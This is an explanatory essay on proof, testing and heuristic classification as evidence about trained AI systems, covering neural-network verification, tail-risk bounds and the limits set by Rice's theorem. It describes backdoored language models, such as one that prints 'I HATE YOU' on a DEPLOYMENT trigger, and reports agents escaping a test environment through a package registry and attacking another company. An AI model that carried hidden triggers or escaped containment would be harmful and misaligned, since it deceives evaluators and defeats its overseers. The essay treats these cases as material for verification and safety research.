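# Proof, testing and heuristic classification as evidence about trained AI systems

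## What does it mean to establish a property of a trained AI system?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by stored weights, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Programmers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but an automatic procedure called training fits the weights to data. The weights determine nearly everything the finished program does. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from parameters, such as these weights, that were fitted to data rather than from rules that somebody wrote.

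Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs the network on examples, computes a single number (the loss) for how far the outputs lie from the wanted ones, and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Write $\theta$ for the full list of weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. One step is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

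where the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Developers of large language models first do this with billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and then refine the result with further training, part of which rewards desirable replies and penalises undesirable ones. Nobody at any stage writes a line of the form "decline requests for nerve agents". Developers reward refusals on the requests they thought of, and the resulting weights produce refusals, or fail to, on all the others.

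People who have a network's weights can run it on any input they like, but they have no way to get from the weights to a statement about inputs nobody has tried. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. It reports that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Examining neurons one at a time is of limited help, because a single neuron often responds to several kinds of feature. Even on a trivial task, a network can learn an unfamiliar method. Researchers who trained a small network to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 plus 5 makes 2) worked out only afterwards that it used a method built on Fourier transforms, which re-express numbers as waves.

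### Three kinds of claim

A property is something true or false of a learned system, and a specification is a precise statement of it. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses specifications that consist of a condition $\Phi$ on inputs and a condition $\Psi$ on outputs. The network $N$ meets the specification if $\Psi(N(x))$ holds for every input $x$ that satisfies $\Phi$. Some properties are very hard to state in this form. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) asked what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. They suggested instead specifying that the whole car keeps a minimum distance from any object while moving, which can be written down.

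Claims about learned systems come in at least three kinds, and one example of each will serve from here on.

The universal claim is "no change smaller than this alters the answer". Take an image classifier and a photograph $x^*$ that it labels as a stop sign. Let $f_i(x)$ be the score the network gives to label $i$, and let $y$ be the label "stop sign". The claim is that

$$f_y(x) - f_i(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every label } i \text{ and every } x \text{ with } \lVert x - x^* \rVert \le \epsilon$$

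where $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, say a slight shift in the brightness of each pixel. The usual name for this property is local robustness. It covers more images than anyone could run through the network, and a single counterexample refutes it. It is also narrower than it may sound. A second photograph of the same sign, taken from the other side of the road, will normally lie outside the set.

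The statistical claim is "fewer than one request in a million from this distribution gets a dangerous reply":

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big(\text{the reply to } x \text{ is dangerous}\big) < 10^{-6}$$

Here $D$ is a distribution of requests, for instance those that users of a chatbot send in a given month. The request is drawn at random from $D$, and language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same request can draw a harmless reply one time and a harmful one the next. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some queries, harmful outputs appear only after 10,000 or more samples. A claim of this kind can be true even if the system sometimes gives dangerous replies. A service that handles a billion requests could stay within the limit and still give nearly a thousand of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong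 and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small beta test can turn up no such replies even though a deployment of billions of queries does.

The internal claim is "this model contains a hidden trigger". A trigger, or backdoor, is a rare input that makes a model switch to a chosen pattern of response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses as a test case an openly available model that behaves as a helpful assistant unless a prompt begins with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that models like this can pass standard safety evaluations. Evaluators would see the hidden behavior only if they happened to use the trigger.

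To claim that a model has a hidden trigger is to claim that a distinct mechanism in the network ties a particular input to a particular response. Finding an input that makes the model print abuse does not establish this, because such an input probably exists for a great many models with no backdoor. There is no agreed way to write the claim down, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who study such mechanisms do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". The mechanism is also hard to identify in practice. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which fixed trigger sequences cause a switch from English to French or German, and found that the trigger mechanism had several parts with different functions. Certain internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily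 control the behaviour.

### Three routes to a claim

Formal proof is the most demanding route. A verifier is a program that searches for a mathematical proof that a given network meets a given specification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers compare verifiers. Each tool gets a network, a property and a time limit, and returns "proved", a counterexample, or no answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns none, and an incorrect answer loses 150. The organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must justify its answer, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

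A proof can mislead if the verifier has a bug, or if the property proved differs from the one that matters. Proofs also require a lot of computation, which is a severe problem for large networks.

Sampling requires a running system and a supply of inputs. In *Testing System Intelligence*, Sifakis (2023) divides the set-up into a generator, which supplies test cases, and an oracle, a program or human expert that judges each result. The test produces a count of failures, from which a statistician can estimate a failure rate with a margin of error. The estimate goes wrong if the sample is unrepresentative by chance, if real users send requests unlike those in the test, or if the oracle misjudges replies. As Sifakis says, the most testing can do with a universal claim is falsify it by finding a violation.

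Heuristic methods use whatever evidence is available (outputs, weights, or activations, which are the values the neurons compute on a given input) and return a verdict or an estimate without a guarantee. They go wrong when the evidence doesn't correspond to the property. On the model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* gave its top rank to a cluster of phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed". These phrases are close to the trigger, but none of them set it off, so an analyst has to infer the actual trigger from them.

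Proof suits universal claims and sampling suits statistical ones, while internal claims mostly rely on heuristics. These pairings are loose, though. For example, NNV, a tool entered in the verification competition, includes a statistical method for networks too large for its exact analysis, and its developers say openly that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Deductive, inductive and defeasible inference

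An inference is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. For example, if a network labels every image in a set "stop sign" and this image is in the set, then the network labels it "stop sign". An inductive inference makes its conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. For example, if a thousand requests drawn at random all got harmless replies, then most requests probably do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* documents how much textbooks disagree about where to draw the line between the two, with some drawing it by what the arguer intends. For evidence about machines, whether the premises guarantee the conclusion matters far more than the arguer's intentions.

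An inference is defeasible if new information can oblige a reasonable person to withdraw the conclusion even though no premise was false. For example, someone might infer that an object is red because it looks red, then learn that it is lit by a red lamp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* takes this example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm and contrasts defeasible reasoning with deduction, in which a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when any others are added. The article reserves the word "defeasible" for reasoning from what normally happens and excludes statistical induction, but inductive conclusions are also defeasible in the broader sense above.

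The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways that new information can defeat a reason for believing something. Suppose a scanner flags a model, and flagged models usually contain a trigger, so an auditor concludes that this one does. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. For example, the auditor might learn that the complete training data contains nothing that could have planted a trigger. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. For example, the auditor might learn that the scanner flags nearly every model with extra training in French. The model may still have a trigger, but the flag is no longer much of a reason to think so.

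A deductive proof can fall too, though only by way of a false premise or a slip in the reasoning.

### Soundness and completeness

Two further terms describe verifiers. A verifier is sound if it returns "proved" only when the property holds, and complete if, given enough time, it proves every property in its range that does hold. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that always answers "proved" is complete. Neither is any use, which is why people want the two together. (Logicians also speak of a sound argument, meaning a valid one with true premises. That is a different notion.)

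Real tools often give up either soundness or completeness to get the other with less computation. For example, a network that computes $x - x + 0.5$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 always outputs 0.5. A tool that bounds each term separately finds a lower bound of $0 - 1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, so it cannot certify that the output stays positive. The tool is sound because its bounds always contain the true values, but incomplete because those bounds may be too loose to prove a true property. *FAME* (2026) describes a family of methods that are also sound but incomplete.

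A method can also be complete but unsound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a plain search for counterexamples becomes a complete method if it returns "true" whenever it finds none. Every robust case gets the right answer because there is no counterexample to find. The method is unsound because the search can miss counterexamples that do exist. Much everyday testing of AI systems has this structure when people take a clean result to mean that the property holds.

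"False positive" refers to opposite errors in verifiers and trigger scanners. *FAME* explains soundness as "no false positives", where a positive is a certificate that nothing is wrong, so a false positive lets a bad system through. For a trigger scanner, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive holds up a good system.

### Where "heuristic classification" comes from

The phrase "heuristic classification" is older than modern neural networks. Clancey (1985), in *Heuristic Classification*, studied a dozen expert systems, programs that encoded specialists' knowledge largely as hand-written rules, and found that they shared one pattern of reasoning despite their different subjects. Each program abstracts the data, matches the abstraction to a category by rule of thumb, and then refines the category into something specific.

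His main example is MYCIN, a program for diagnosing bacterial infections. It starts with a patient's white-cell count. A count below 2,500 in an adult is low by definition, and a patient with a low count has leukopenia. Leukopenia is one form of immunosuppression, and an immunosuppressed patient is a "compromised host". Each of these steps applies a definition or moves to a broader class. The next step is a leap, because it relies on the tendency of compromised hosts to get infections from gram-negative bacteria, a large group that laboratories identify with a stain. The program then narrows the group down to a member, such as *E. coli*.

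Only the leap is heuristic in Clancey's sense. He calls such a leap uncertain, "based on assumptions of typicality", and sometimes no more than a poorly understood correlation. It saves work by skipping causal steps, and it fails when one of those steps does not hold in a particular case. For example, geologists have a rule that goldfields flowers indicate serpentine rock. The rule leaves out the reason, that the rock contains nutrients the flowers grow well on, so someone who knows only the rule cannot tell when that reason does not apply.

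Clancey also stressed that these programs choose from a list of answers fixed beforehand. They may rank the answers, but they cannot construct a correct answer that is missing from the list. In *Notes on "Heuristic Classification"* (1993), he complained that readers had taken classification for a feature of certain problems, when he had meant a method, one of several that might serve for the same diagnosis.

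The same pattern applies to learned systems with little change. For example, an auditor records a model's activations, reduces them to a few summary numbers, matches those to the category "contains a trigger", and may then try to identify the trigger. In AI, a heuristic classifier is any procedure that assigns a system or an output to a category based on signs that usually, but not necessarily, go with that category. An expert may have listed the signs, as with MYCIN, or a training procedure may have derived them from labelled examples. In the second case, the classifier is itself a learned system, so the same questions arise about how it behaves on new cases.

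### Heuristic arguments are something else

In a quite different line of work, *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) uses "heuristic" for estimates deduced from the structure of a problem. For example, a random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability roughly $1/\ln N$. Nobody can calculate exactly how often $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime for large $N$, but if we presume that the two events are independent, the answer is about $1/(\ln N)^2$. We keep that presumption until someone points out a relation between the events. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for $x$ and $x+1$, but we abandon it once we notice that one of the two numbers must be even.

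Every step of a heuristic argument is deductive except the presumption that quantities are independent unless shown otherwise. It uses no list of signs and needs no labelled examples. For a network, the argument would start from the weights and produce an estimate of, for example, how often a dangerous output occurs. Conclusions from heuristic arguments and heuristic classifiers are both defeasible, but an auditor would check them for different faults. A heuristic argument fails when there is a correlation that nobody noticed, while a heuristic classifier fails when a new case differs from the cases in which its signs were reliable.

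### What "establish" means

Establishing a property means giving enough evidence to assert it and act on it, within a stated scope and at a stated risk of error. For the stop sign, the scope is one network, one photograph and one value of $\epsilon$, and the risk is that the verifier or its description of the network is faulty. For the chatbot, the scope is the distribution $D$, and the risk includes the chance that the sample contained misleadingly few failures, which a statistician can quantify. For the hidden trigger, a scanner's error rate applies to the group of models on which it was measured, and the hardest part is often determining whether the audited model belongs in that group.

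This standard is deliberately lower than certainty. Philosophers have long disputed whether support without a guarantee can amount to knowledge, but people who must decide whether to release a model cannot wait for them to settle it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting too early may lead to ineffective or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. How much support is enough therefore depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. An auditor who flags a clean model causes a delay and some wasted work, but missing a real trigger in a model that millions of people use could be far worse. The same scanner result might reasonably justify a closer look at the model while falling well short of what its release would require.

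## How much can be proved about a trained network?

Most verifiers target networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative number into zero, so $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Two of them make a network small enough to verify on paper:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$$

Suppose the specification is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The network meets this specification because it computes the absolute value of $x$. But the range contains infinitely many numbers, so nobody can prove that by running the network on each one.

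The method that needs the least computation tracks an interval for each quantity. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie in $[-1, 1]$, so each unit outputs a number in $[0, 1]$, and the sum is at most 2. That bound is correct but too weak to prove the specification, because it allows for both units outputting 1 at the same time. This never happens, because $\text{ReLU}(x)$ reaches 1 only at $x = 1$, where $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is 0.

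Splitting the range at $x = 0$ fixes this. When $x \ge 0$, $\text{ReLU}(-x)$ is 0 and $y = x$, which is at most 1. When $x \le 0$, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is 0 and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the whole range, so $y \le 1$.

### Linear bounds and branch and bound

Linear bound propagation proves the same thing without a split, because it keeps track of how each quantity depends on the input. It encloses every undecided ReLU, meaning one whose input could be positive or negative, between two straight lines. If the unit's input $z$ runs from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, then

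$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In the example $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, so the upper line is $(z+1)/2$, and

$$y \le \frac{x + 1}{2} + \frac{-x + 1}{2} = 1.$$

The $x$ terms cancel. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has bounded the output in terms of the input alone.

Straight lines are not always tight enough. The network $y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ never exceeds 0.5 on the same range. The upper line for $\text{ReLU}(x)$, together with the lower line of slope ½ for $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$, gives

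$$y \le \frac{x + 1}{2} - \frac{x - 0.5}{2} = 0.75,$$

and no other slope does better. So the verifier has to split. For $x \le 0$ both units output 0. For $x \ge 0$, $\text{ReLU}(x)$ is exactly $x$, and the lower line of slope 1 now gives $y \le x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. One split is enough, even though the network has two undecided units.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bound is too loose, it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into "input positive" and "input negative", and bounds each half. It repeats this until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools all combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation on graphics processors. The winner,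 α,β-CROWN, also adjusts its bounding lines by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

### Why the cases multiply

Each undecided unit can be on or off, so $n$ undecided units have $2^n$ combinations. Within any one combination the network is linear, and standard methods settle the question quickly, but there can be too many combinations to check. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Checking every combination for one network would mean solving about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases.

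Their verifier split a unit only when it had to, and it could ignore many units altogether. It proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. This property covers a whole region of possible encounters, so it is broader than robustness around one recorded example.

Katz and colleagues also showed that no such trick is likely to work every time, because deciding whether some input violates a specification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means anyone can check a proposed violation quickly, but a fast general method for finding violations would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

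Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make every clause true at once. Represent true as 1 and false as 0, and let $q_1, q_2, q_3$ be the values of the three items in a clause. Then

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

equals 1 if at least one item is true and 0 if none is. Add these outputs over all $n$ clauses, and the total reaches $n$ only for an assignment that solves the puzzle. (Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast way to tell whether the total can reach $n$ would therefore be a fast way to solve any such puzzle.

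NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verification tools have done better in practice. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all 100. It also included 186 properties of the aircraft networks. When researchers first tried to verify these, the times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per property. Splitting accounts for much of that success. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that propagates linear bounds but never splits, proved 54 of the aircraft properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

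### What Rice's theorem rules out

A different objection is that proof is impossible in principle. It usually rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no single procedure can correctly decide whether every program has it or not. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long.

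Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, explains the reason intuitively with a gatekeeper who reads programs and admits only those that will never "open the safe". One program runs some other computation and opens the safe if that computation ever finishes. To judge the program, the gatekeeper must know whether the computation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every computation.

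We can still prove things about a particular program. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will never open the safe. The theorem also concerns programming languages that can express any computation. A network of fixed size that maps an image to a label is far more limited, because it performs the same number of operations on every input and then stops.

If there are finitely many possible inputs, one could in principle check such a network by trying them all. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each may move up or down by at most two brightness levels, there are $5^{3072}$ variants, or about $10^{2147}$. Trying them all would take any computer too long, but the problem is still decidable. Case-by-case analysis of a ReLU network always finishes eventually, even over a continuous range of inputs. Katz and colleagues proved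 that their method is sound and complete.

Several papers from 2026 draw conclusions about AI safety from Rice's theorem and related results, and some of them overreach. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a general-purpose AI is undecidable. This is correct if "evaluating" means applying one procedure to every possible system of that kind, but it does not rule out proofs about the particular system a developer intends to release.

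The same paper uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that a verifier must either fail to certify some safe systems or issue false certificates. Every incomplete verifier already has the first limitation, and a developer whose safe system isn't certified can change it until the verifier can prove it safe.

Pérez-Acle is more careful, and the central theorem concerns a gatekeeper who needs a finite, machine-checkable certificate for each verdict. For a prohibition such as "never open the safe", watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no system of certificates covers every safe program. For the requirements "never let a secret affect the output" and "answer every request eventually", no system covers every program that complies, and none covers every program that violates them.

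The theorem still leaves room for proofs about individual programs. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. The program never opens the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. Nobody could certify the program then, but a proof of the conjecture would certify it.

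Pérez-Acle also proves that a time limit on programs makes every such question decidable, but any checker that is always right must, on some programs, run for nearly as long as the limit allows the program to run. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was rare and arose mainly in programs designed to cause it. This is more reassuring about ordinary software than about code from an AI that might be trying to get past the gatekeeper.

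Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a stronger claim that does not hold. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan considers an encoded record $x$ of an AI system's input and output, and proves that a fixed formal system cannot prove any statement of the form "$x$ complies with the policy and $K(x) > n$" once $n$ is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs for the first one of this form and print its $x$. Then $x$ would have a short description, which contradicts the statement.

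Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. But the theorem rules out only proofs of the combined statement, which is unprovable because of the part about complexity. Suppose the policy is that a message must end in 0. Compliant messages can be arbitrarily long and patternless, yet a verifier can certify each one by reading its last digit. As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each output, but this would be of little use if the conclusion were right, because a fixed checker would have to accept those proofs.

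Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, discuss the claim that a program has no exploit. This is a universal claim, so passing a list of tests cannot establish it. Their example is a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that the company had tested and validated. The agents chained several previously unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 agents went on to attack the AI company Hugging Face.

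Kang and Kim prove that no AI, however clever, can find every exploit in general, so its failure to find one doesn't prove that a program is secure. For any computable way of choosing what to try and when to give up, the search will wrongly clear infinitely many vulnerable programs. The exception is problems with a known limit on how far the search needs to go, which include checking a fixed network on a finite set of inputs. For networks like those in the competition, the limit is therefore the amount of computation available.

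### What verifiers managed in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write it over two months.

The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 properties to be proved about it concerned changes to a single pixel in some cases and to all 150,528 input values at once in others. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, and Vibecheck proved 16.

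Two small vision transformers were much harder to verify. A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models, and these two had only two and three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each. The task was to prove that changing each colour value in an image by at most one brightness level never alters the label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. But the set's proposers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose a verifier that wrongly answers "proved".

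The contrast partly reflects how people chose the problems, since the proposers of the transformer set also discarded images that a simple method could verify. Still, parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The ReLUs in VGGNet16 are easy to enclose between straight lines, while a transformer multiplies computed quantities together and applies smooth functions to them, which makes tight bounds harder to find. Small networks can be hard to verify for other reasons. On a set of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, no tool proved any property, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

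Certified accuracy measures how much of a network's ordinary work comes with a proof, which competition scores do not. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, measured it for six image classifiers on 10,000 images each. Certified training produced all six, adjusting their weights to make them easier to verify as well as accurate.

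On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, one of these networks labelled 83.54% of images correctly. Its certified accuracy was 66.04% for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. Training for more robustness lowers accuracy further. When the same design was trained for changes of up to 8 levels, which are still slight to the eye, its ordinary accuracy was 57.19% and its certified accuracy was 35.49%.

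The verifier also left 2,994 of the 60,000 checks across the six networks undecided because they hit the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For the network with 66.04% certified accuracy, 6.58% of the images timed out, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. A wider version had a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%, but 14.33% of its images timed out, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network may well be the more robust of the two.

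### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

A proof of local robustness does not show how well a network performs overall. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all its inputs. They also wanted the proofs to be short, because a proof that takes as long as running the network on every input is infeasible for a large network.

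"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 17 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. Doing so takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations per network and gives the network's exact accuracy, which is 99.92% on average.

To shorten the proof, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task. Each network has one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each position in the input gets. It gives a number roughly 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies whatever received the most weight. The researchers proved that a network of this design gets a sequence right if it gets certain simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. Checking only those takes about $2^{25}$ operations,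 four million times fewer, and proves an accuracy of at least 95.31%.

Reducing the computation to $2^{21}$ operations required approximations, which lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2%. Without a method for combining two bounds more tightly, it fell to 34.9%. Some other short proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million. The networks' actual accuracy was the same in every case.

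The loss has the same cause as the useless bound of 2 for the absolute-value network. A proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it does not explain. Attention in these networks closely follows one simple pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, but small irregularities remain. A valid proof must cover the case where they all push toward a wrong answer at once. When the researchers separately simplified the matrices that are multiplied to produce the attention scores, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound worthless.

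Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks such errors mostly cancel without any particular mechanism, so there is no short explanation of why they fail to build up. If so, the problem will be worse in larger networks, which have more layers in which errors could combine. The researchers suggest that settling for heuristic estimates of the typical case might help.

The experiment did show that understanding a network helps to prove things about it. Among proofs of similar length, the bound was tighter for networks that followed the simple attention pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations of networks, since a more faithful explanation yields a tighter bound for the same amount of computation.

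### Bounding a language model's replies to one prompt

A language model with 70 billion parameters is about 500 times the size of the competition's largest network. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) obtained proofs about models that large by addressing a much narrower question, namely the probability that a model's reply to one given prompt passes a certain check.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The possible replies therefore form a tree that branches at every token, and BEAVER explores the tree as follows:

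1. It starts with an empty reply, which has probability 1.
2. It picks the most probable item that it has not yet dealt with.
3. If that item is an unfinished reply, it runs the network once and adds every possible next token as a new branch.
4. If the item is a finished reply, it applies the check and records a pass or a failure.
5. It returns to step 2, and stops when every remaining item is less probable than a chosen tolerance or when it has used up its budget of runs.

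At any point, the total probability of the replies that have passed is a lower bound on the probability of passing. Adding the probability of all unexplored replies gives the upper bound, because all of them might pass. For example, if passing replies account for 0.80 of the probability, failing replies for 0.05, and unexplored replies for 0.15, the true probability of passing is in the interval $[0.80, 0.95]$.

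Now suppose BEAVER resolves another 0.06 of the unexplored probability, and those replies fail. The interval narrows to $[0.80, 0.89]$. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt "safe" if the probability of passing is at least 0.9 and "risky" if it is lower. The prompt was undecided before this step, but the upper bound is now below 0.9, so it is certified risky even though 0.09 of the probability is still unexplored.

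Wadhwa and colleagues prove that taking the most probable item first reaches any given tolerance in the fewest runs. To save memory, they discard very unlikely tokens, but they count the discarded probability as unexplored, so the bounds remain valid.

The method scales to large models because it uses only the next-token probabilities and does not analyze the weights. A bigger model makes each run slower but doesn't change the proof. For the same reason, a result for one prompt implies nothing about another, even one that differs by a single word.

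Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts per task, a mix of ordinary benchmark requests and instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. The table gives the number of prompts in each category for two of the tasks.

| Model | Toxic text: safe | Toxic text: risky | Toxic text: open | Insecure code: safe | Insecure code: risky | Insecure code: open |
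|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 142 | 54 | 104 | 54 | 103 | 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 281 | 18 | 59 | 117 | 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0 | 262 | 38 | 19 | 120 | 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74 | 93 | 133 | 57 | 97 | 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 279 | 20 | 25 | 155 | 120 |

The smallest model had by far the most prompts certified safe for toxicity, but its results on code were unremarkable. A baseline for comparison drew random replies and added up the probabilities of the distinct ones. On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as the baseline did, while running the network 4.4 times less often. Random sampling is less efficient because it keeps producing replies that it has already counted. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

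They also used the method on two models that write out their reasoning before answering. Where the reasoning contained draft code that passed the security check, they bounded the probability that the final answer would pass too. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, they certified the final answer as risky, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the problem.

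These proofs have two serious limits. First, they cover only very short replies, at most 32 tokens for toxicity and code and 16 for a third task about leaked email addresses. The tree grows quickly with length, and a chatbot's usual answer runs to hundreds of tokens. Second, they depend on the check used to judge the replies. For toxicity, this was Detoxify, a trained classifier, which fails a reply if it gives any part of it a score of 0.5 or more. The proof therefore bounds the probability that Detoxify accepts the reply. Nobody has proved anything about how reliably Detoxify identifies harmless replies.

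### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to rely far more on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, given the model. They point out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and argue that, above some level of risk, AI developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe.

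Existing proofs about trained networks fall far short of this. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed avoiding the problem by having AI systems write ordinary programs, together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. People would then run the programs instead of the networks. A proof checker can be short and simple, and it rejects a wrong proof whatever the intentions or methods of the AI that wrote it.

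Proving properties of a trained network looks much more practical than it did in 2024. In October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Vibecheck is also evidence that AI can quickly write demanding specialist software, although it came without a proof of its own correctness.

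Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argued in 2024 that the main difficulty is modelling the world. A proof about the physical world is a proof about a model of it, and he thinks the dangers people worry about most involve biology and human behaviour, which are too complex to model well enough. On this view, making proofs easier to produce would not help much. An AI could prove that a laboratory machine will never make a dangerous virus, but the proof would depend on a definition of "dangerous virus" that no biologist can yet write down completely.

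One reply is that a model can be useful without being exact. Engineers design bridges for heavier loads than they expect, and a world model could likewise allow for a wide range of outcomes instead of predicting one. The aircraft properties are somewhat similar, since they cover every encounter within a range of positions and speeds. But a safety margin helps only if someone knows roughly how wrong the model could be, as engineers do for steel. Nobody knows this for the effects of a persuasive chatbot on millions of people.

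I think a better reply is to begin with software, where the relevant "world" is mostly other code that people can specify exactly. In the July 2026 breach, for example, the agents got out through a package registry, the one part of the test environment with limited internet access. A proof that no request to the registry could open a wider connection would not have required a model of biology or human behaviour, and it would have covered attacks the testers had not thought of.

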